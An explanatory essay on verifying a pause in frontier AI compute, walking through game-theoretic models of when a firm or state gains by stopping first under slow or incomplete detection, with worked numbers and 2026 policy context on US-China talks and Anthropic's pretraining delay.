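# Verifying an AI compute pause: the incentive to stop first when detection is slow and incomplete

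## What a compute pause is and what a monitor must establish

A compute pause is a halt to the use of large amounts of computing power to develop more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Two rivals may agree on one, or one side may begin alone. "Compute" here means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the work they do. Proposals for a pause usually concern the rivalry among the leading American AI companies or the one between the United States and China. In either case, a side may sincerely want everyone to stop but not want to stop first, because it loses ground for as long as its rival continues. How much it loses depends on how soon the rival notices the stop and whether the rival then stops too.

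To build a stronger model, developers need chips, data, engineers and algorithms (the methods by which the chips turn data into a model). Outsiders can hardly monitor the last three, since a new method can spread by email or when an employee changes jobs. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, only a few firms can make the advanced ones, and thousands of them run together in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, described access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic wants to keep chips away from China, which is a different aim from a pause, but a pause relies on the same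 two facts, that development needs chips and that governments have some control over them. A pause is more likely to slow progress than to stop it, because researchers can keep finding better methods for whatever computing they have left.

There are several things a developer could halt:

- **Large training runs.** A run ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Halting it holds back the next model directly, but the developer can save the half-trained model and pick it up again on any later day.
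- **Experiments.** Researchers try out methods on smaller runs before they commit to a big one. Each run uses little compute, so a developer can scatter them.
- **New data centres.** Construction is slow and hard to hide. Halting it does nothing about the chips already at work elsewhere.
- **Chip purchases.** These leave invoices and shipping records, and again a halt leaves the existing stock alone.

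Roughly speaking, the halts that an outsider could most easily see are the ones that take longest to matter.

### The race as a game

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the AI race as a game between two firms, in which each firm's result depends on what both choose. The players may also be states. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops. During the race and afterwards, each earns profit continuously, at a rate that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

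Both sides also face a disaster hazard, λ, which is the chance per unit of time of an event that permanently ends both sides' payoffs. If the hazard is a constant 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years of racing is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, and disaster is certain if the race never stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so if both firms stop developing it, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

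That last assumption favors pausing, and a later paper by the same economists drops it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the risk depend on how far the best system is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness. The threshold advances at its own fixed rate, so if both firms pause while they are ahead of it, the danger persists until safety catches up. In the earlier paper a stop is also final, whereas in the later one a firm chooses a speed between zero and one, with zero being a pause, and can resume at any time. Real pauses look more like this, so a monitor has to keep checking that a firm is still paused.

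A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A race can have more than one equilibrium, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each side gets 10 if both stop and 6 if both race, and if only one stops, it gets 3 and the other gets 8. Each side then does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, since stopping gets it 10 rather than 8 if the rival stops, and racing gets it 6 rather than 3 if the rival races. Both stopping and both racing are therefore equilibria. Both sides prefer the first, but neither can bring it about alone. With these numbers, a side should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to stop too.

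Fudenberg and Koh find this kind of coordination problem when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further. When the risk is low, each firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does, and better monitoring alone would not make either firm want a pause.

The invented numbers don't account for time. In a real race, the rival may see the first side stop and then stop too, so the first side gets the poor payoff only between the two stops. The two papers formally analyze how the length of that interval affects the decision to stop.

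### Confirming a stop and catching a hidden continuation

In this setting, "detection" can mean confirming that a rival has stopped or catching a rival that claims to have paused but continues development in secret. A side that has stopped wants its rival to know, so it has reason to let inspectors in and share its electricity bills. A side that is cheating wants to hide its work, but it will still readily let inspectors into buildings it has emptied.

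A monitor can find no violations even when a rival is still training. Suppose a rival announces a pause, and its largest known data centre then draws less power and shuts down its cooling plant. The monitor has good evidence that this building is not training anything, but the rival promised to stop in every building it owns or rents. If it has moved the work to a site the monitor doesn't know about, the first building will look the same as if the rival had really stopped.

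If the monitor finds the second site and establishes that a large training run is under way there, it has a conclusive signal that training has not stopped. A signal is conclusive if it can occur only when what it indicates is true. A single quiet building is much weaker evidence, because it cannot prove that training has stopped.

A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that the rival has stopped, but the monitor cannot be certain as long as the search can miss a secret site. Suppose the monitor initially puts the probability that the rival has stopped at 50 percent, and the search has a 60 percent chance of finding a secret site if there is one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the rival has stopped rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 percent. With a 90 percent chance of finding a site, it rises to about 91 percent.

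A rival that honours the pause can still keep its data centres busy, because the chips that train models also run finished models for customers, which a pause on development allows. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a busy data centre is being used to serve customers or to break the pause.

Four terms describe how well monitoring works:

- **Detection lag** is the time between an act, whether a stop or a violation, and the rival's learning of it. If a secret run starts on 1 March and the other side learns of it on 1 May, the lag is two months.
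- **Coverage**, written c, is the probability that monitoring will ever reveal a given stop or violation, however long one waits.
- **A missed violation** is one that monitoring never reveals. Its probability is 1 − c. A violation that comes to light after a year is late, which may be just as harmful, but the monitor has not missed it in this sense.
- **A false alarm** is a report of a violation that did not happen. It can wreck a pause that both sides were keeping.

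Monitoring can also wrongly report that one side has stopped, which may tempt the other into stopping alone. Monitors face a trade-off between missing violations and making false accusations. A monitor who raises the alarm at every unexplained power bill will miss few violations but accuse many honest operators.

Lag and coverage are easily confused, and the theory mostly concerns lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay, which is relevant to confirming a stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's private progress becomes visible after a fixed delay, which is closer to the problem of hidden continuation. In both, the information eventually arrives unless disaster comes first, so coverage is effectively complete, which real monitoring can't guarantee.

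Coverage also differs from the share of the world's chips that monitors can see. If monitors can account for 90 percent of a cheating rival's chips, the rival will do its secret work on the other 10 percent, and the chance of catching it may be far below 90 percent. But those chips may be too few for the run it planned.

The available tools include satellite imagery, chip tracking and reports from cloud providers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, sort the approaches into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They also stress that, before any of these tools are used, a broad aim must be turned into a concrete claim that someone can check. "No run above this size has taken place at any of these sites since 1 March" is closer to such a claim than "We have paused", though it doesn't cover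 sites missing from the list.

### The political setting in 2026

People who run AI companies have said publicly that they want to stop only if others stop. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, and added that such an agreement is very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange.

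According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research means AI systems building their successors. The heads of the companies joined them on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

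They endorsed something short of a compute pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing requires companies only to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to halt training. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside staff with access like an employee's, whom he regards as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, where he concedes that checking compliance is a challenge. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition is why their proposals depend on other companies and governments acting too.

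On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) carries both governments' texts, which match closely except that Beijing's keeps the word AI. Neither text, as quoted there, mentions a pause or any way to check one. IFP has urged Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, but the autumn's talks covered other subjects. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more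 cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and noted that the meeting came days after new American restrictions on technology exports. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States would oppose anything to "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

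The nearest thing to a pause that autumn was a delay at one company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

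Outsiders probably cannot confirm even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. It still accepts that something moved, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That is a sensible reason to trust the prospectus, but it involves no observation of the chips. Embedded evaluators might be able to observe them, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

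As of 1 December 2026, no verified compute pause appears to be in force, either among the companies or between the two governments. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible anyway, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Stopping first works as a signal only if Beijing can tell that the American laboratories have stopped.

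## When stopping first pays if the stop is seen at once

Suppose Beijing could detect a stop at once. No real monitoring is that good, but this case shows how much of the problem would remain if it were. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* starts with this case and adds slow detection later. The theorems below come from the paper's August 2026 revision. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists a newer version from November, which may differ in detail.

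The two firms in the model are identical. They start with the same technology and advance at the same speed, so a firm's level of technology is the time it has spent in the race. A firm that stops never restarts, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much.

Only the leader's technology determines the disaster hazard, λ, so a trailing firm adds no danger, and one firm's stop does not end the danger while the other keeps going. One can picture disaster as lying at some unknown level of technology, which firms will never reach if they stop before it. Each firm adds up its future profits, discounted at a rate r and weighted by the probability that disaster has not yet struck.

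### The rule for stopping

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and the firm is deciding whether to develop for one more month. The extra month would permanently raise its profits but would also risk a disaster that ends them. If the month would add 3 percent to profits, the firm should go on if the chance of disaster is 2 percent and stop if it is 4 percent.

Let π be the firm's current rate of profit and g the proportional rate at which π grows as the firm advances while its rival stands still. If the firm stopped now, its future profits would be worth π/r, where r is the discount rate. Continuing for a short time dt adds g × dt × π/r to that value, and the expected loss from disaster is λ × dt × π/r. The firm therefore continues while g is greater than λ and stops when g falls to λ. The discount rate drops out because a higher rate shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion,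 so in this model patient firms stop no sooner than impatient ones.

For two firms that are level, the rule gives the frozen-rival ceiling, τR, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would advance no further. That belief is too optimistic while the rival is still racing. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the stopping point of a firm that persistently but wrongly believes its rival is about to stop.

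### Why no equilibrium passes the ceiling

With perfect monitoring, neither firm goes beyond this point. The proof uses backward induction, working out what happens at the last decision and reasoning back from there.

A firm that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped will stop at once. The rival really has stopped, so the optimistic belief is correct, and by the definition of the ceiling the firm gains nothing by going on. If the rival stopped at a lower level, the firm has even less reason to continue, because a weaker rival has less of the market left to lose.

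Suppose both firms are still racing when they reach the ceiling. Each can work out that if it stops, its rival will see this, become the only firm racing, and stop too. The firm that stops first therefore ends up level with its rival and out of danger. Continuing is worth less than stopping even if the rival stands still in the meantime, and less still if the rival keeps advancing, so the firm stops. The argument extends to more than two firms, since each knows that the remaining ones will see its stop and follow.

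At the ceiling, a firm loses nothing by stopping first because the other firm follows immediately. If news of the stop were delayed, the first firm would lose ground and the hazard would continue until the other firm found out. The proof also requires each firm to be certain that its rival is rational, and it establishes a limit on the race only if the ceiling is finite.

There is also a lower limit on how far the firms go before they stop. Whichever firm stops last has a rival that is level with it or behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains at least as much, proportionally, from advancing against a stronger rival as against a weaker one. The last firm racing therefore goes at least as far as a firm whose rival never advanced, a limit they call the monopolist's stopping point. The two firms cannot stop together before that point in equilibrium, because either would do better to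 continue alone.

### A worked contest

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a score contest, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly a lead in technology affects the shares. The proportional gain from advancing is β + γ × the rival's share. Suppose β is 0.3, γ is 1, and the hazard at technology level t is λ = 0.2 × e^(0.4t).

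When the firms are level, the rival's share is one half and the gain is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 when e^(0.4t) = 4, which gives a ceiling of about 3.47. The floor assumes the rival is still at the start, where its share is 1/(e^t + 1). The gain then falls as the firm advances and equals the hazard at about 1.91, which is the floor.

The benchmark for both stopping points is a hazard of 0.3, where the firms would stop if they could bind themselves to stop together. Neither firm gains share while both advance, so the only gain from continuing is the growth of the prize.

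| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard there | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stop | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Frozen-rival ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

The inputs are illustrative and do not estimate any real danger. With these values, even perfect monitoring guarantees little. In one equilibrium, both firms stop together at the ceiling, and by then disaster has probably already happened. Monitoring ends the race, but at more than three times the level the firms would have chosen together.

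The three points differ because of rivalry. If γ were zero, so that a lead brought no extra share, all three would coincide at 1.01. If γ were 2, the ceiling would rise to 4.68, while the floor would fall to about 1.60, because a firm so far ahead would have hardly any share left to win. A more dangerous technology lowers the ceiling, which would be zero if the hazard started at 0.8 or above. If the hazard stayed constant at any level below 0.8, there would be no ceiling, however good the monitoring.

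A firm can also gain by stopping first before it reaches the ceiling. Suppose γ is 2 and one firm stops at level 4. Its rival now has a weaker competitor, gains less by advancing, and stops at about 4.22 instead of 4.68. The first firm ends up with a 39 percent share instead of half, but its chance of getting from level 4 to the end of the race without disaster rises from 46 to 80 percent. With a discount rate of 0.1, stopping at 4 is worth about 8 percent more to the first firm than if both firms raced on to the ceiling.

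Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm has the fixed role of stopping first. With the other values unchanged, that firm stops before the other once γ exceeds roughly 1.8. Below that, it would lose more from its reduced share than it would gain from a shorter race, so both firms continue to the ceiling.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

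People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Monitoring that shows a rival has stopped gives a side reason to stop too only if the race is instead a coordination game.

The worked contest with γ at 1 contains both games. Between levels 1.01 and 3.47, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would gain by stopping together but either would carry on if it saw the other stop. A pause there would need penalties for continuing, and monitors would be useful mainly for deciding when to impose them. From level 3.47 onwards, a firm that sees its rival stop wants to stop too. People who disagree about which game describes the AI race may partly be disagreeing about how far the race has progressed.

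*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, derives an explicit dividing line. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of the two will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

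A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. If the gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, both keeping to the baseline and both accelerating are equilibria. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 12. With c at 10, a country gets 72 by accelerating alone and 70 if both keep to the baseline, so it accelerates. With c at 15, it gets only 67 by accelerating alone, so it does better to keep to the baseline as long as the other country does too.

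If the rival is accelerating, c makes no difference, because both countries will bear it anyway. So in this model it never makes sense to hold back while the rival accelerates, however severe the danger. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

They also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Suppose both countries start at the baseline pace and switch permanently to the accelerated one if either accelerates. When p is close to 1, both can keep to the baseline pace even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both earn more before AGI arrives by going slowly than by racing. If AGI seems likely to arrive next round, the threat of switching loses most of its deterrent effect, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

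In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more optimistic about self-interest. They consider a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They give a safe win a value of 1 and assume that losing control does harm C, which is greater than 1. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of researchers, while a state that wins after "pausing" has none. Since a pausing state can still win, their pause is closer to very careful development than to a compute pause.

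Suppose the two states are level and the loser gets nothing. The paper plots results for two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, its formulas give racing as the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states will pause if each trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. At the higher level of uncertainty, a burst of speed has less effect on who wins, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

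Pausing while a rival races can make sense here because only the winner's safety counts, so the danger is gone if a careful state wins. It never makes sense in the RAND model, where one reckless country is enough to bring the full harm on both, whoever wins. The RAND assumption seems closer to a race in which training itself is dangerous. In such a race, a lone pause helps only if it persuades the other side to follow.

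Roussel and colleagues also find that a large lead can result in the leader pausing while the laggard races. If the leader has about a 95 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it will pause at almost any positive C, even against a rival that races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, even if it knows the leader has paused, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level, so this case does not arise in their baseline.

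In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a coordination game, a side whose rival has stopped expects to gain more by going on alone than it expects to lose from the added danger.

A side may prefer that nobody build the dangerous system even if the risk of disaster is small. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −D, and a world in which nobody builds the system is worth 0. A side that builds it alone, with a probability q of disaster, has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − qD. It prefers that nobody build it if q is greater than 1/(1 + D), which is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

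This condition does not include the harm from losing to the rival, because neither side loses while both are stopped. The RAND and moratorium models include it because one side may still win after both have chosen restraint. A real halt might therefore be easier to sustain than it is in those models. But fear of losing still matters to a side that doubts its rival will keep its word.

In both models, the two sides also have the same view of the danger. If the United States thought disaster was likely and China did not, China might not stop when the United States did, however quickly it learned of the American stop.

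The prospect of a severe disaster does not stop a race by itself, either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in markets above a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much of the pressure comes from the prize and how much from each firm's neglect of the danger it creates for others. Competing firms start with a research share of 50 percent. If the contest is removed but firms still neglect the danger to others, the share falls to 0.33 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 12 percent. If the contest remains but each firm counts the whole hazard, the share falls to 3.1 percent and the probability is 33 percent. However, the starting share is an assumption, and it largely determines how much of the pressure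 the model attributes to the contest.

Governments could try to change these incentives by making developers liable for disaster. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concludes that the race can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin, and derives how much private liability that would take. In the worked contest with γ at 1, a liability equal to the value of all a firm's future profits would double its loss from disaster and lower the ceiling from 3.47 to 1.73. But a firm destroyed by disaster cannot pay, so governments would have to collect the money beforehand, perhaps as a deposit or through compulsory insurance.

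## How detection delay changes the incentive to stop first

At the frozen-rival ceiling, a firm can stop first without loss only if its rival sees the stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Detection occurs at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. If time is measured in years and ω is 4, the average delay is three months.

A rival that hasn't yet learned of a stop is equally likely to learn of it in the next week, however long ago the stop happened. Some stops are therefore detected almost immediately, while about 37 percent take longer than the average and 5 percent take more than three times the average.

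News that a rival has stopped is conclusive, but it doesn't show when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing does not know whether its rival is still racing or stopped last week.

### What the first stopper loses during the lag

Until its rival finds out, a firm that stops first sees its profits shrink, because its own technology stands still while the rival's advances. The firm cannot restart, so it never makes up the lost progress. It is also no safer during the delay, because the disaster hazard continues while the rival is still advancing.

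Once a rival learns that the first firm has stopped, it stops immediately if it is at or beyond the ceiling. The danger then ends, and the first firm keeps its remaining profits. A rival that learns of the stop before reaching the ceiling may continue for a while, as it would under perfect monitoring, so the first firm has to wait longer.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two values at a moment when both firms are racing and neither has heard anything:

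- The **race value** is what a firm expects if both race forever.
- The **stop value** is what it expects if it stops now while its rival races until it learns of the stop and then does whatever is best for itself.

The stop value rises with ω, the speed at which the news arrives. If the news never arrived, the stop value would always be lower than the race value, because the firm would face the same danger and earn less. A firm beyond the ceiling would do better to stop if the news arrived instantly. There is a threshold, ω̄, between these extremes, and when ω is below it, stopping first is never better than racing forever.

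### Deriving the threshold

The threshold has a simple formula in one of the paper's examples. A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's advances. (In the score contest, β was the growth of the prize.) The hazard λ is constant and greater than α, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too. The race has, in effect, already reached the ceiling. With instant detection both firms would stop immediately, so any continued racing is due to the lag.

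The example is stationary, meaning that the choice between stopping and racing looks the same at every moment. If profits grow or shrink, the values of stopping and racing change by the same factor, so one can express each as a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit.

If both firms race forever, each firm's profits grow at α − β. The firm discounts them at r for impatience and at λ for the chance that disaster has already struck. The race value is therefore

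V_R = 1 / (r + λ − α + β).

If a firm stops first, its profits shrink at β, and it discounts them at r + λ until the news arrives. From then on it keeps its remaining profits forever with no risk, which is worth 1/r for each unit of profit. Averaging over the possible lags gives

V_S = (1 + ω/r) / (ω + r + λ + β).

Setting the two equal gives the threshold, but there is a more intuitive way to get there. A firm that goes on racing increases its value at the rate α through its own progress. A firm that stops gives this up in return for a chance ω, per unit of time, that its value will jump to 1/r. At the threshold these are worth the same:

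ω × (1/r − V_R) = α × V_R.

Substituting for V_R and rearranging gives

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

If the average detection lag is longer than (λ − α + β) / (rα), a firm would rather race forever than stop first.

### Two sets of values

For their main illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set r at 0.1, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. Then ω̄ is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, and the firms can tolerate an average lag of 15 time units. If α and β stay the same but r is 0.3 and λ is 0.6 (values not from the paper), ω̄ rises to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, and the tolerable lag falls to about 2.3 time units.

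| Average lag | Stop value, paper's values | Stop value, second set |
|---|---|---|
| News never arrives | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.23 |
| 2.3 | 2.97 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 3.08 |
| Instant | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| *Race value, for comparison* | *1.18* | *1.54* |

With an average lag of 5, stopping first is clearly worthwhile under the paper's values and a mistake under the second set. Neither set is an estimate. All four numbers are rates per unit of time, and the unit could be a month or a year, so we can't convert the 15 into calendar time without evidence about how fast the danger and the profits grow. Nobody has measured λ for AI development, and the answer is sensitive to it.

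The paper's values also fail its own condition for this example, that r must be greater than α − β, because r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The error appears to be harmless. The condition would keep the value of joint racing finite if there were no hazard, but with a hazard it is enough that r + λ, here 1.1, is greater than α − β. The threshold of 1/15 therefore still holds. The second set of values meets the stated condition, since 0.3 is greater than 0.25.

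### Why a firm might accept such a long lag

The firm is willing to stop first at an average lag of 15 time units, even though disaster strikes on average after one unit of racing. At that lag, the chance that the rival learns of the stop before disaster strikes is ω/(ω + λ), or 1 in 16. The firm accepts these odds because racing forever is certain to end in disaster, and a safe future is worth 10 against a race value of 1.18. A firm may therefore tolerate a lag that leaves disaster very likely. Under the second set, the chance at the threshold is 5 in 12. The firm requires better odds there because a safe future is worth only 3.33 against a race value of 1.54.

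The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the lag is random. With an average lag of 15, there is some chance that the rival finds out in the first few weeks or months, and most of the benefit of stopping comes from these early discoveries. If the news always took exactly the same time, the longest tolerable delay would be about 2.3 units under the paper's values, not 15, and about 1.1 under the second set. A monitor that reports only at fixed, widely spaced intervals would therefore be much less useful to a first stopper than one with the same average lag that sometimes reports early.

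### What moves the threshold

Starting from the paper's values and changing one at a time:

- Doubling the discount rate r halves the tolerable lag, from 15 to 7.5.
- Raising the gain from own progress, α, from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts it to about 7.9.
- Doubling the hazard λ lengthens it to 35.
- Doubling the loss from the rival's progress, β, lengthens it to 20.

Under perfect monitoring, the discount rate did not affect when a firm stopped. It matters when detection is delayed because the firm that stops first bears the loss immediately but benefits only after others learn that it has stopped. A company that has to satisfy investors this year would therefore need faster monitoring than a government that can wait. α also has an effect because a firm benefits from its own progress only while it is still racing.

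A more dangerous technology makes the lag more dangerous for the first stopper, but it reduces the value of racing forever even more. Greater danger therefore makes stopping first easier to justify, mainly because the alternative is so bad. At a hazard of 2 and an average lag of 35, the news still has only about a 1 in 70 chance of arriving before disaster.

β works the same way, which is more surprising because a firm that loses a lot when its rival advances also loses more during the lag if it stops first. But those losses end when the rival stops, whereas in a race both firms keep reducing each other's profits indefinitely. Fierce competition therefore lowers the race value more than it lowers the stop value.

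This last result depends on the model's assumption that the first stopper's profits shrink smoothly as it falls behind, and that it keeps what is left. If a rival could gain a decisive military or commercial lead during the lag, the first stopper might lose everything before the lag ended, or find that its rival no longer had a reason to stop. The formula leaves out this possibility, which probably worries governments most. The RAND model described earlier, in which one country wins outright, is closer to it.

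### When news is too slow

If ω is below ω̄, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain. Each firm expects the other to keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so neither gains by stopping first at any date. This equilibrium exists in both the general model and the stationary example, but it would not exist under perfect monitoring if the ceiling were finite.

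Fudenberg and Koh stress in a footnote that this is the worst equilibrium and that there are others in which both firms stop. Suppose the average lag is 30 and the other values are the paper's. A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears news gets 1.18 from racing and 0.96 from stopping, so it races. But if both firms expect each other to stop today, a firm gets 10 by stopping today and only about 2.1 by racing until it has proof that its rival stopped, so it stops. The payoff from waiting is lower because the firm's own racing keeps the danger going.

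When monitoring is slow, a pause cannot rely on one side stopping first and drawing the other along. Both sides could still stop on an agreed date, provided each is confident that the other will keep to it. Agreeing on a date could change what two racing sides expect of each other in a way that one side stopping alone could not.

If the values stay the same but news arrives at any rate above 1/15, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by stopping first at any date. Fudenberg and Koh report that the race then ends in finite time in every equilibrium of the stationary example.

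### The temptation to stop second

A firm may do better by stopping first than by racing forever, but still prefer that its rival stop first. This makes the contest a war of attrition, in which each side keeps losing until one gives way, and the side that holds out longer does better. Fudenberg and Koh trace the continuous-time version to John Maynard Smith's 1974 work on conflicts between animals. In 1986, Fudenberg and Jean Tirole used a related model for firms in a declining industry, where each firm would like the others to leave first.

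In an AI race, the prize for holding out is what a firm gets from having its rival stop first, compared with stopping first itself. Let V_W be the value to a firm of racing beside a rival that has already stopped at the same level, and stopping as soon as it finds out. In the stationary example,

V_W = (1 + ω/r) / (ω + r + λ − α).

This is the formula for the stop value with λ − α in place of λ + β. During the lag, the firm that is still racing gains α from its own progress, while the one that has stopped loses β to its rival's. Both face the same hazard. The second stopper's advantage therefore builds up at a rate of about α + β for as long as the lag lasts, which is 1/ω on average. Each unit of profit is worth 1/r once both have stopped, so when detection is fast the prize is roughly

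(α + β) / (rω).

With the paper's values and an average lag of 0.1, the first stopper gets 8.90 and the second gets 9.53, so the prize is 0.63, compared with 0.75 from the approximation. At a lag of 0.01, the prize is about 0.07 and the approximation is almost exact. At a lag of 1, the first stopper gets 4.68 and the second gets 6.88, so the prize is 2.20.

Both firms also lose value while neither stops. Compared with an immediate joint stop, delay reduces a firm's value by about (λ − α + β)/r per unit of time. With the paper's values, a firm whose position is worth 10 loses 7.5 per unit of time. Faster detection reduces the gain from outlasting the rival but not this loss, so neither firm can rationally hold out for long. At an average detection lag of 0.1, holding out makes sense only if the firm expects its rival to stop within about 0.1 units of time, and this falls to about 0.01 units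 at a lag of 0.01.

### How far past the ceiling

In the general model, the same reasoning gives a limit on the overshoot, which is how far the leading firm goes beyond the frozen-rival ceiling. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω in every equilibrium, so halving the average lag roughly halves the limit.

The theorem requires a tail condition, which restricts what happens if the race goes on far beyond the ceiling. Let κ₀ be the lowest proportional rate, at any point from the ceiling on, at which a rival's progress erodes a firm's profits when the two are level. Let Λ be the highest value that the sum of the hazard and the erosion rate can reach while a stopped firm waits for its rival to notice. The condition is that κ₀ is above zero, so that racing side by side always erodes the firms' profits, and that Λ is finite, so that a first stopper's losses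 during the lag can't grow without limit.

The limit applies when ω is above a second, higher threshold:

ω_cap = eΛ(r + Λ) / κ₀,

where e is about 2.718. The expected overshoot is then at most

1/ω + eΛ / (κ₀ × (ω − ω_cap)).

The first term, 1/ω, is the average time it takes one firm to learn that the other has stopped. The second term covers the wait for someone to stop first. A firm can always stop now and lose at most a fraction Λ/ω of the value of a joint stop, so it will keep racing only if it expects to do at least as well. Since joint racing steadily destroys value, a firm that keeps racing must expect the race to end soon. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of the race lasting another 1/(r + Λ) units of time without a stop is at most ω_cap/ω. The same limit applies to each following interval, so the chance of a long race shrinks geometrically.

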